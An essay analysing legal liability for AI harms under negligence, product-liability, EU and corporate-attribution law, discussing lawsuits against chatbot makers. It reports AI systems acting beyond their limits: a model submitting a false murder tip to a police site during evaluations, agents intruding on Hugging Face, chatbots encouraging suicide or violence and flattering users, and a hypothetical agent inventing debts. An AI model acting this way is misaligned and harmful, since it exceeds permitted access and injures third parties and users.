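In *Reasonable AI* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis instead proposes a negligence standard for the AI system itself. Ramakrishnan groups this with proposals that measure a system's performance against a statistical baseline. A court might compare a diagnostic system's error rate with that of careful doctors. If the system did worse, the court would treat it as negligent and hold a company liable. The claimant would not need internal emails showing that someone had skipped a test.

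The comparison gets harder as people rely more on AI. Once nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic system, its error rate is also theirs, so the system can never fall below the baseline. General-purpose models have no obvious baseline to begin with. If an assistant that runs a house makes a mistake and burns the house down, it is unclear whether a court should compare it with a butler, an electrician or another assistant.

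A system can also behave reasonably when its developer has not. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible because it used an unreliable database its developer had supplied. The model's use of the database may have been reasonable, but the developer should still be held responsible for supplying it.

Statistical baselines therefore seem most useful for narrow tasks with a common measure, such as crashes per mile driven. For other tasks, a system's record is better used as evidence about the people who built it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest something similar in *Operational Agency*. They would examine a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, and use the results to trace fault to developers, deployers and users without treating the system as a person. This fits the composite tool view because the court still judges people.

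### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman committed a mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and the state is conducting a criminal investigation of the company over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the civil suit. It argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and that it had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

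The argument about warnings has considerable support. American courts do not generally require people to warn strangers about what someone else may do. California's highest court made a well-known exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten a particular person, but it based the exception on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A Florida appeal court refused to follow that decision in 1991.

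The claimant has a stronger case if she can show that ChatGPT's answers increased the danger. She could then argue that OpenAI, like the holder of the anthrax, helped to create the risk and so had an ordinary duty to take care. This argument would be far more persuasive if ChatGPT gave the gunman detailed help with an attack than if it gave him general facts he could have found in a library.

OpenAI's claim that it could not have known also needs testing, because a company can be negligent for failing to learn what a reasonable company would have found out. Suppose that ten of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. A monitoring system that catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Reporting everyone flagged to the police would be unreasonable, but having staff read the flagged conversations might be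 well worth the cost. If the gunman's messages would have stood out in such a review, the fact that nobody at OpenAI read them is no defence.

OpenAI has apparently also raised free speech as a defense. A woman whose husband died in the attack argues, probably in the same case, that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a separate suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

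### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites during evaluations and internal work. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

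A negligence claim would almost certainly fail for lack of damage, since the tip injured nobody and at most wasted some police time. But the lack of harm doesn't show that Anthropic took enough care. A false tip about a murder could send officers to an innocent person's door, and a reasonable developer would weigh that risk against the burden of preventing it.

The easiest precaution would have been to block the model from submitting anything to an outside website unless the test required it. If it did, software could have alerted staff whenever the model filled in a form, with the fastest review for police and other government sites. Someone could then have read the tip within a day or so and told the police what it was. Staff could have done this with an ordinary log of web traffic and without understanding why the model sent the tip, so the two-month delay looks hard to justify.

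On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical account of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. After that, any developer whose models had internet access during tests had good reason to search its own logs for similar behaviour.

Detecting the tip and reporting it are separate duties, and existing tort law gives less support to the second. A company that has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, which could mean warning the police if a false tip had put someone in danger. Once a site has discarded the tip as spam, this reason to report it largely disappears. The public still has an interest in knowing about the failure, but negligence law does little to protect that interest.

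### When looking for risks is costly

Liability may even discourage developers from investigating dangers, because investigations create records that a claimant can use in court. The records can help prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a general problem with tort law, but an especially worrying one for AI, because much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies that face the lawsuits.

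He suggests several laws that might help. A developer that lost a negligence case could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent evaluators. It could also owe them if it caused a catastrophe by not using a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. In some of these cases, its directors and officers could be personally liable.

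Extra damages for concealment would have to be large to deter it. Suppose an incident exposes a developer to $10 million in damages, and the victim has only a 20% chance of discovering the cause without the developer's help. Disclosure costs the developer $10 million, while silence has an expected cost of $2 million. Silence remains cheaper until the total award after concealment reaches $50 million. Even then, the penalty depends on a successful lawsuit, so it would do nothing about the Philadelphia tip.

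The rule about evaluators takes effect earlier, because a developer has to hire them before it knows whether anything will go wrong. Its weakness is that the developer chooses and pays them. Penalizing a developer for omitting a precaution that a competitor takes would reinforce the *T.J. Hooper* decision, but only where outsiders can find out that the competitor takes it.

Legislators could also keep safety reports out of court. Congress already bars claimants in air crash lawsuits from using accident investigators' official reports. A similar rule for developers' own reports would let companies be candid with less legal risk, but it would deprive victims of some of the best evidence. The rule would be easier to defend if it covered only reports made promptly to a regulator and left the underlying logs available to claimants.

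Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can remove the problem. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do.

### A duty owed to the government

In September 2026, US senators discussed a duty of care for AI developers. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". Under the proposal, the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

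Under the plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan. The company would have to produce evidence of care before any harm occurred, whereas in a negligence case the victim has to produce evidence of carelessness afterwards. Avoiding an investigation would therefore no longer protect the company. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and without a definition, companies and officials would face the same uncertainty as juries.

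The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. News reports did not make clear whether this would affect negligence claims, which mostly arise under state law. If it did, victims could lose a remedy in return for a duty that only the government could enforce. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in urging senators to preserve strong state laws and to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

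President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, and Speaker of the House signalled that the chamber would not act before the November elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, who had taken part in the talks, published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The negotiators do not appear to have introduced a bill since the talks stalled.

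## Liability for AI systems as defective products

A victim who brings a product liability claim can start with the product that injured her, rather than with what the company did wrong, as she would in a negligence claim. If ChatGPT is a product with a defective design, OpenAI may have to pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the victim never learns who approved the design.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours treating AI systems as products partly because outsiders can seldom see how developers work. She traces modern products liability law to the arrival of the car. Before the New York case *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), only the dealer who had bought a car from the manufacturer could sue the manufacturer over a defect. The ruling opened the way for drivers and pedestrians to sue careless manufacturers. By the 1960s, courts also held manufacturers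 liable for defective products even when they had taken all reasonable care.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a bottle of Coca-Cola that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. Liability for such defects is strict. Manufacturing defects will probably be rare in AI, because every copy of a model is normally the same. A corrupted file that disabled the safeguards on one server's copy of the model might be an example.

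A design defect affects every unit, because the design is dangerous. A product has a warning defect if the manufacturer fails to tell users about a danger that it knew or should have known about and that they would not notice on their own. Most complaints about chatbots allege both kinds of defect.

Courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The Third Restatement also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and kept the benefits. Sharkey says that few courts have adopted this requirement, but that most now use some form of risk-utility test, which brings design claims close to negligence.

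The consumer-expectations and risk-utility tests can lead to different results. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a common medicine. The company could argue that consumers know chatbots make mistakes, so the answer was no more dangerous than they expect. It would probably lose under the risk-utility test if an inexpensive check against a list of maximum doses would have caught the error. Now suppose a homework app for twelve-year-olds starts a sexual conversation. Parents do not expect that, so the app could fail the consumer-expectations test even if nobody had yet built an equally useful app that never did it.

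California, where families have brought many of the suits against OpenAI, lets a claimant use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test, although the first is available only where jurors' everyday experience is a sufficient guide. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps her a great deal, because the company has the results of the tests run on its product.

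A person injured by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer, the distributor, the retailer and the maker of a defective component. A model that one company trains and another builds into its app is arguably a component. How these defendants divide the damages among themselves is a separate question.

### Product or service

Strict product liability does not apply to services, so an accountant who gives bad advice is normally liable only if she was careless. The Third Restatement counts some intangible things as products but excludes services, as Sanchez (2026) notes in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. A chatbot resembles the accountant because it gives each user different advice, but it also resembles a mass-produced good because the same model serves millions of people.

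Information has always been hard to classify under product liability law. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. But when readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill from mushrooms picked with its help, a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the book's contents were thought and expression rather than products. Sharkey reports that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom, and asks whether the system's answer was more like the charts or the book.

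She proposes that courts instead ask whether a company mass-produces the system and exposes the public to widespread harm. Under this test, ChatGPT is a product, while a model fine-tuned on one law firm's files may be a service. Mass production seems the better of her two criteria, because a large accounting firm can also do widespread harm and nobody calls its advice a product.

In a suit that a father brought over his son's suicide, Google has argued that the changing outputs of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). A California state court accepted a similar argument about social media, reasoning that a product is a static thing. According to the practice guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), other courts instead ask whether a particular feature works like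 a product component or safety mechanism. An age check fits that description well, but the wording of a chatbot's answer does not.

The classification matters because software companies have long disclaimed liability in their terms of use. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the result a "liability wall" and notes that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago. He doubts that the disclaimers will hold up for AI. He suggests letting AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developer and customer, in return for protection from tort claims. One of his readers objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would not help set the amount.

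### Harm outside the sale

Bystanders injured by a product on the market can bring product liability claims. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a suit alleging that OpenAI designed its AI in a way that fed a mentally unwell man's delusions. The man killed his mother and himself. Her estate would need to show that a defect in ChatGPT led to her death, but not that she had ever used it.

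A product liability claim requires a product on the market, so Hugging Face could not have brought one over OpenAI's in-house test. Its loss would not have qualified either, because product liability generally covers bodily injury and damage to property other than the product itself, while contract law governs purely financial loss. Four advocacy groups avoided these obstacles in November 2026 when they sued five AI developers over similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute about business practices and asks for a court order instead of damages.

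Open weights are a harder case. A company that posts a model for free to attract customers might count as a distributor, just as it would if it handed out free samples, but a hobbyist probably would not. The company would argue that somebody else had changed the model. Sharkey answers with *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others had added. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning its model on child sexual abuse material. But the precedent supports her suggestion only weakly, because the duty in *DeVries* applied to equipment that required the dangerous part, and an image generator works without such fine-tuning.

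Sometimes the alleged failure is in the company's decisions rather than its product. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, victims sued OpenAI over the alleged shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the later suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. If that is true, a better chatbot might have made no difference, because the staff had already noticed the danger.

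### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a Florida case. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, became deeply attached to characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to simulated people, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app and not "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report harmful conversations. Claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices also survived, and the judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.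 At that stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, so she decided only that the law could give Garcia a remedy if Garcia proved them.

The judge held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, although it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google later supplied the specialised chips and cloud services the app needed. Google would not have been liable as a component maker merely because Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had published. The judge also allowed a claim that Google knowingly helped to distribute a defective product, because its own researchers had warned that users might see too much meaning in a chatbot's words.

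In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman fears that such reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build with its model, and expects that developers would then stop letting others build on their models. The ruling is narrower. A component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in an integration that made the finished product defective. A developer with a sound model and no role in designing the app therefore has a good defence. But a developer whose model readily encourages suicide might be liable for every app that contains it, which seems reasonable.

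All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the case because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the companies could rely on their users' rights. But she said they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, and she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that they are. Goldman finds this plainly wrong, since speech is words strung together, and thinks Conway should have asked who was speaking.

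Goldman also rejects the line between the app and the ideas in it, because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it does. This is a strong objection to the complaint that the characters seemed too human, since they seemed human largely because of what they wrote. It is weaker against the complaint about age checks, which a company can add without changing the conversation. Goldman thought an app could not be defective for lacking age checks because the government could not constitutionally require them. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, so that argument no longer works as a general rule.

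In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, so no appeal court will review Judge Conway's decision. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court documents did not include the settlement amounts (Axios, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

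### The suits against OpenAI

The family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's allegation that the company could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the family can prove this, they have an alternative design that OpenAI itself had built, which could matter a great deal under the risk-utility test.

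In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raine case with eleven others under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The title is not a ruling on product liability, because the judge was deciding only whether one court should manage the suits together. The lawyers who asked for the grouping said that ChatGPT had defective features that fostered dependency by storing intimate details in its memory, imitating human empathy, flattering users and pressing them to keep talking.

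About two dozen suits had been filed by late July, and the families' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Four more individuals or families sued in San Francisco in October. The judge has begun planning litigation that could last years, and no jury appears to have decided any of the cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

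One of the October suits shows that the line in *Garcia* may be difficult to apply. Mathias Habib was 15 when he died. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. A court would not call a book of pessimistic philosophy a defective product. The family has a better argument about ChatGPT's design. In the complaint, they allege that the safeguards were insufficient and that OpenAI built ChatGPT to maximise engagement. Unlike a book, ChatGPT can adapt to a lonely reader to keep him engaged.

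State governments have mostly relied on deception claims rather than product liability. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and with Florida's earlier suit, similar claims are now before courts in nine states. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. A state that can prove deception does not need to prove that ChatGPT is a product. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which would be hard to challenge under ordinary product liability law.

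### The Meta verdict and a case about services

On 25 March 2026 a California jury found against Meta in a case about the design of social media. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had caused her addiction, depression and suicidal thoughts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected Meta's argument that the First Amendment barred the case, and let the jury treat the design of the algorithms as the company's own conduct, separate from the posts that other people had written. The law firm Epstein Becker Green called the verdict a watershed in an April 2026 article.

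The verdict is less clearly a victory for strict liability, since the firm describes the claim as one about negligent design. But the jury accepted that engineering choices can injure people even when the content comes from someone else. Chatbot developers may have a weaker defence than Meta, because no other user wrote the chatbot's answer. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have also rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post.

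In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life treats ChatGPT as a provider of professional services. It alleges that a person without a lawyer used ChatGPT to conduct litigation, and that the chatbot interfered with a contract, abused the court process and practised law without a licence. Nippon Life points out that ChatGPT scored 297 on the bar exam but has not been admitted to practise in any American jurisdiction.

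A product claim would probably have failed because the insurer was not the user and its complaint concerns neither injury nor property damage. The services theory could also fail, because bar rules address people who present themselves as lawyers or do a lawyer's work, and a court may decide that the litigant was acting for himself with a tool. In April, the case was still at an early stage.

### The European directive

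The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The United Kingdom still has a 1987 statute based on the 1985 rules, and it is unclear whether that statute covers software supplied on its own.

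Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. A developer that keeps control of its model is also liable for defects that later updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

Suppose a mother in Milan claims that a chatbot caused her son's psychiatric illness, which counts as damage if doctors recognise it. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes this if the chatbot did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned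 in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the mother only has to show that a defect or its causal link to the illness is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, the developer is the manufacturer of its model. A company that builds the model into its own product is liable for the whole product, and a company that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control also becomes a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside the course of business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for it.

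A company can also avoid liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. Developers will surely raise it, since nobody can fully predict what a model will do, but it should be hard to use for well-known failings such as flattery or invented facts.

Information is still not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's highest court heard the case of an Austrian reader who had followed a newspaper column that mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Applying the old rules, the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will compare a chatbot's answers to that column, and claimants will reply that a chatbot generates the advice rather than carrying it. European courts may then face much the same problem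 as Judge Conway.

Only human beings can claim, and damage to property or data used exclusively for work is not covered. Hugging Face would therefore have no claim. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in cases outside the product rules, but the European Commission dropped it in 2025. Victims in those cases now depend on the negligence law of each member state.

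### Two American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable in the developer's place if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to take away users' rights under the Act. Because the rule would be federal, claimants would not have to argue in each state over whether a chatbot is a product.

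The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It covers general-purpose models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and that could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. Training such a model would take nearly four months on ten thousand chips that each perform a million billion operations a second. The bill would classify these models as products. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Like the institute's bill on catastrophes, it would not allow either the defence that the model acted on its own or contracts that pass the developer's liability to other businesses.

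The threshold spares universities and start-ups, but it is a poor measure of danger to a child. The model behind a companion app may fall well below it, so a family like Garcia's could still have to argue about whether the app was a product. The bill also requires courts to consider the developer's testing and safety protocols when they decide whether a model is defective. The usual question is how safe the product is, but under the bill the company's conduct would also count.

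### A release schedule as the danger

Under all these rules, the AI system is the dangerous thing and the company is its maker. If the company is itself a dangerous tool, the people who control it may run it so that it keeps producing risky models, even if most of those models turn out to be safe.

The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Suppose a company releases ten models in two years. With proper testing, each would have a 0.5% chance of a disastrous flaw, but the chief executive cuts the tests to beat a rival, which raises the chance to 2%. The chance that at least one of the ten models has such a flaw then goes from about 5% to about 18%.

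If all ten models are sound, there is no defective product and nobody to compensate, although the company has exposed the public to nearly four times the risk. If the seventh model is flawed, the people it harms can sue over that model. The release schedule would help explain why the flaw was missed, but the court would be judging the model's design, and the company could replace the model and keep the schedule. A court could find the decision to release negligent, but only after somebody had been harmed. A regulator or court that treated the company as the hazard could act on the schedule itself by requiring more time for testing before the next release.

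California's attorney general came close to this approach in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI and called the company itself a "public nuisance", accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community, and a government can ask a court to end it without proving that a particular product is defective. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law applies to companies that sell products. In 2017 a California appeal court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing that it poisoned children, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a manufacturer's marketing of opioids.

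## When an AI system's act counts as the company's own

A family can show that a chatbot was defective without showing that anybody meant harm. But fraud, computer intrusion and most other serious crimes require that somebody knew or intended something. A company has no mind, so courts use rules of attribution to decide whose acts and states of mind count as the company's, and almost all of these rules ultimately rely on those of a human being.

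### Whose mind counts

American federal courts use the broadest rule, respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). Diamantis (2021) explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that judges took it from the old law of agency. It attributes to the company whatever an employee does and thinks in the course of the job. The employee must intend to benefit the company, but that need not be the main aim, and the company need not actually benefit. The company can be liable even if the employee disobeys it, which is why Hilton could be liable for what its purchasing agent did out of a grudge. State criminal law is often narrower, and federal prosecutors seldom charge a company over one junior employee's isolated act.

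English criminal courts traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice meant a director or someone close to one. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) traces the doctrine to a 1915 House of Lords case. The doctrine favoured large companies. In 1971 Tesco escaped conviction after one of its shops charged more for washing powder than the price on a poster, because the manager who had failed to check the shelves was too junior to count as Tesco. Parliament widened the rule in 2023 for fraud and other economic crimes, and has since moved to extend it to crimes in general. Under the wider rule, as Slabe describes it, a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority counts as the company.

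Some American courts also add together what different employees know. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly taken out more than $10,000 by handing over several smaller cheques at once. The court reasoned that if one employee knows one part of a reporting requirement, a second knows another and a third knows the rest, "the bank knows them all". Petrin sees this collective knowledge doctrine as the beginning of a modern law of company liability. Diamantis is more cautious and notes that few courts outside New England have adopted it.

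### When nobody knew

These rules can apply even when software carries out the act. Diamantis recounts a case against people who sold posters on Amazon and wrote programs to match one another's prices. The programs ran largely by themselves, but prosecutors had no difficulty charging executives with price-fixing, because humans had agreed on the scheme and built the software to carry it out.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect overdue bills, and the agent starts inventing debts. Fraud requires a dishonest false statement, and under the American rule a prosecutor needs an employee who made one. The engineers who set up the agent never saw the invoices, and the manager who gave it a target wanted it to collect real debts. The agent sent the false invoices, but it is not an employee. The English rule is harder to satisfy, because even an engineer who noticed the invented debts and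 kept quiet would probably be too junior to count as the company.

The collective knowledge doctrine helps a little, because it combines what a company's employees know separately. One employee may know that the agent made up figures in tests, another that complaints have doubled, and a third that nobody checks the invoices. But if no employee has noticed anything, there is no knowledge to combine. The doctrine also doesn't pool aims, so it can't turn several employees' aim of collecting real debts into a company's aim of defrauding its customers.

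Diamantis gives further reasons why looking for a guilty human fails. The programmers often work for a different company from the one using the software. The harm may arise from an unexpected interaction between one company's program, a second company's use of it and a third company's hardware. If a large team wrote the program, each line of code may have been necessary for the harm but not enough to cause it alone. A system that learns from data will also sometimes misbehave even though everyone involved acted properly.

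Encouraging a crime raises the same problem. In England a person who encourages a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it, and Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that very little encouragement is needed. An appeal court thought it would be enough for a husband to say "oh goody" to a man who said he intended to kill the husband's wife. In 2021 a man told a chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied "That's very wise", and the man was later caught in royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who wrote the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge took the chatbot's encouragement into account when sentencing the man, but did not consider whether Replika was liable.

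Krook considers five scenarios in which an AI agent commits a crime, sometimes by hiring unwitting humans for the physical work. He assesses whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired human would be liable in each, and finds no liability in nine of the 20 outcomes. That count overstates the problem, because several of the nine concern the agent, which no court could convict. His more worrying finding is that the developer is almost never clearly liable.

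### How big the gap is

Petrin thinks cases in which nobody is liable are possible but probably rare. Harm can usually be traced to a company's failure in designing, testing, deploying or supervising the system, and a claimant can sue over that failure. The exceptions, on his account, are cases where everybody took reasonable care and the system did something unforeseeable, and cases where the offence requires an intention or knowledge that no human had.

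Civil courts have mostly been able to treat an AI system's acts as the company's own. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fare refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. In 2025 a Georgia court likewise treated ChatGPT's false statements about a radio host as OpenAI's, but it ruled for the company, partly because OpenAI had warned that the chatbot makes mistakes. Petrin concludes from such cases that judges look at what the organisation did, not at whether the AI acted wrongfully.

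Diamantis sees a larger gap. His main example is Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Diamantis argues that no legally responsible human was driving, but prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had the least influence over how Uber tested its cars, and nobody who had designed the testing was charged. On the composite tool view, holding a user of the tool responsible but not its controllers is worse than holding no one responsible.

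Even a small gap in liability can affect what companies do. Suppose a company's human debt collectors cost $10 million a year and cause $3 million in unlawful harm, which the company pays for. An AI system would cost $12 million a year and cause the same harm. If the company had to pay for the harm either way, it would keep the humans. If courts could not attribute the system's acts to the company, switching would save it $1 million a year and leave society $2 million worse off. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* reports Diamantis's prediction that companies will become more and more immune from liability as they move work from employees to algorithms.

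### Treating software like staff

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) would close the gap by extending the rule on employees to algorithms. Courts attribute employees' acts to a company because it controls them and benefits from their work, and a company may control and benefit from its software in the same way. Diamantis calls an algorithm "employed" if a company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's harm just as if a human employee had caused it. The software would not need to be a legal person, because its acts would count as those of the company, which already is one.

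He requires both control and benefit because either test alone would cover too many companies. A cloud host can switch off a customer's model, so a test of control alone might make the host liable for everything the model did. A test of benefit alone might make an investor liable. The combined test easily covers a developer's in-house agents. It is harder to apply to the pharmacy's chat assistant. The pharmacy instructs the assistant, the developer can update it, and both make money from it, so both could count as its employer.

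The employee model also needs a way to establish a guilty mind. Diamantis would infer a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether humans or algorithms carried it out. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to establish, since investigating even one incident can be complex and expensive. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved around 700 agents. He also dislikes that attributing an agent's act to the company ignores how good the company's precautions were, which makes a careful developer as guilty as a reckless one.

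Software can plausibly have intent in the legal sense. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct and sometimes impute it for practical reasons, so they could do the same for AI. Ramakrishnan agrees that an agent that pursues goals can have intent in the sense that matters to tort law, whether or not it is conscious. If an AI agent hired a hitman, for example, its conduct would clearly show planning.

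### What counts as careless for a machine

Carelessness is harder to identify in a model. A human doctor who misses a diagnosis has usually weighed something badly or forgotten to check. A model may produce a diagnosis with no reasoning that anyone can follow, so it is unclear what a court would be calling careless. Ramakrishnan rejects the statistical answer to this problem, for the reasons already described, and argues that courts should examine the developer's care rather than the model's.

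In one of his examples of what goes wrong otherwise, a user tells one of a developer's chatbots that she is thinking of suicide. A week later she asks a different model on the same website for a list of tall buildings nearby, and it gives her one. The second model had no information suggesting that she was at risk, so it was not careless. But the developer could have made sure that the second model received the warning, and the developer's liability should not depend on which model she used.

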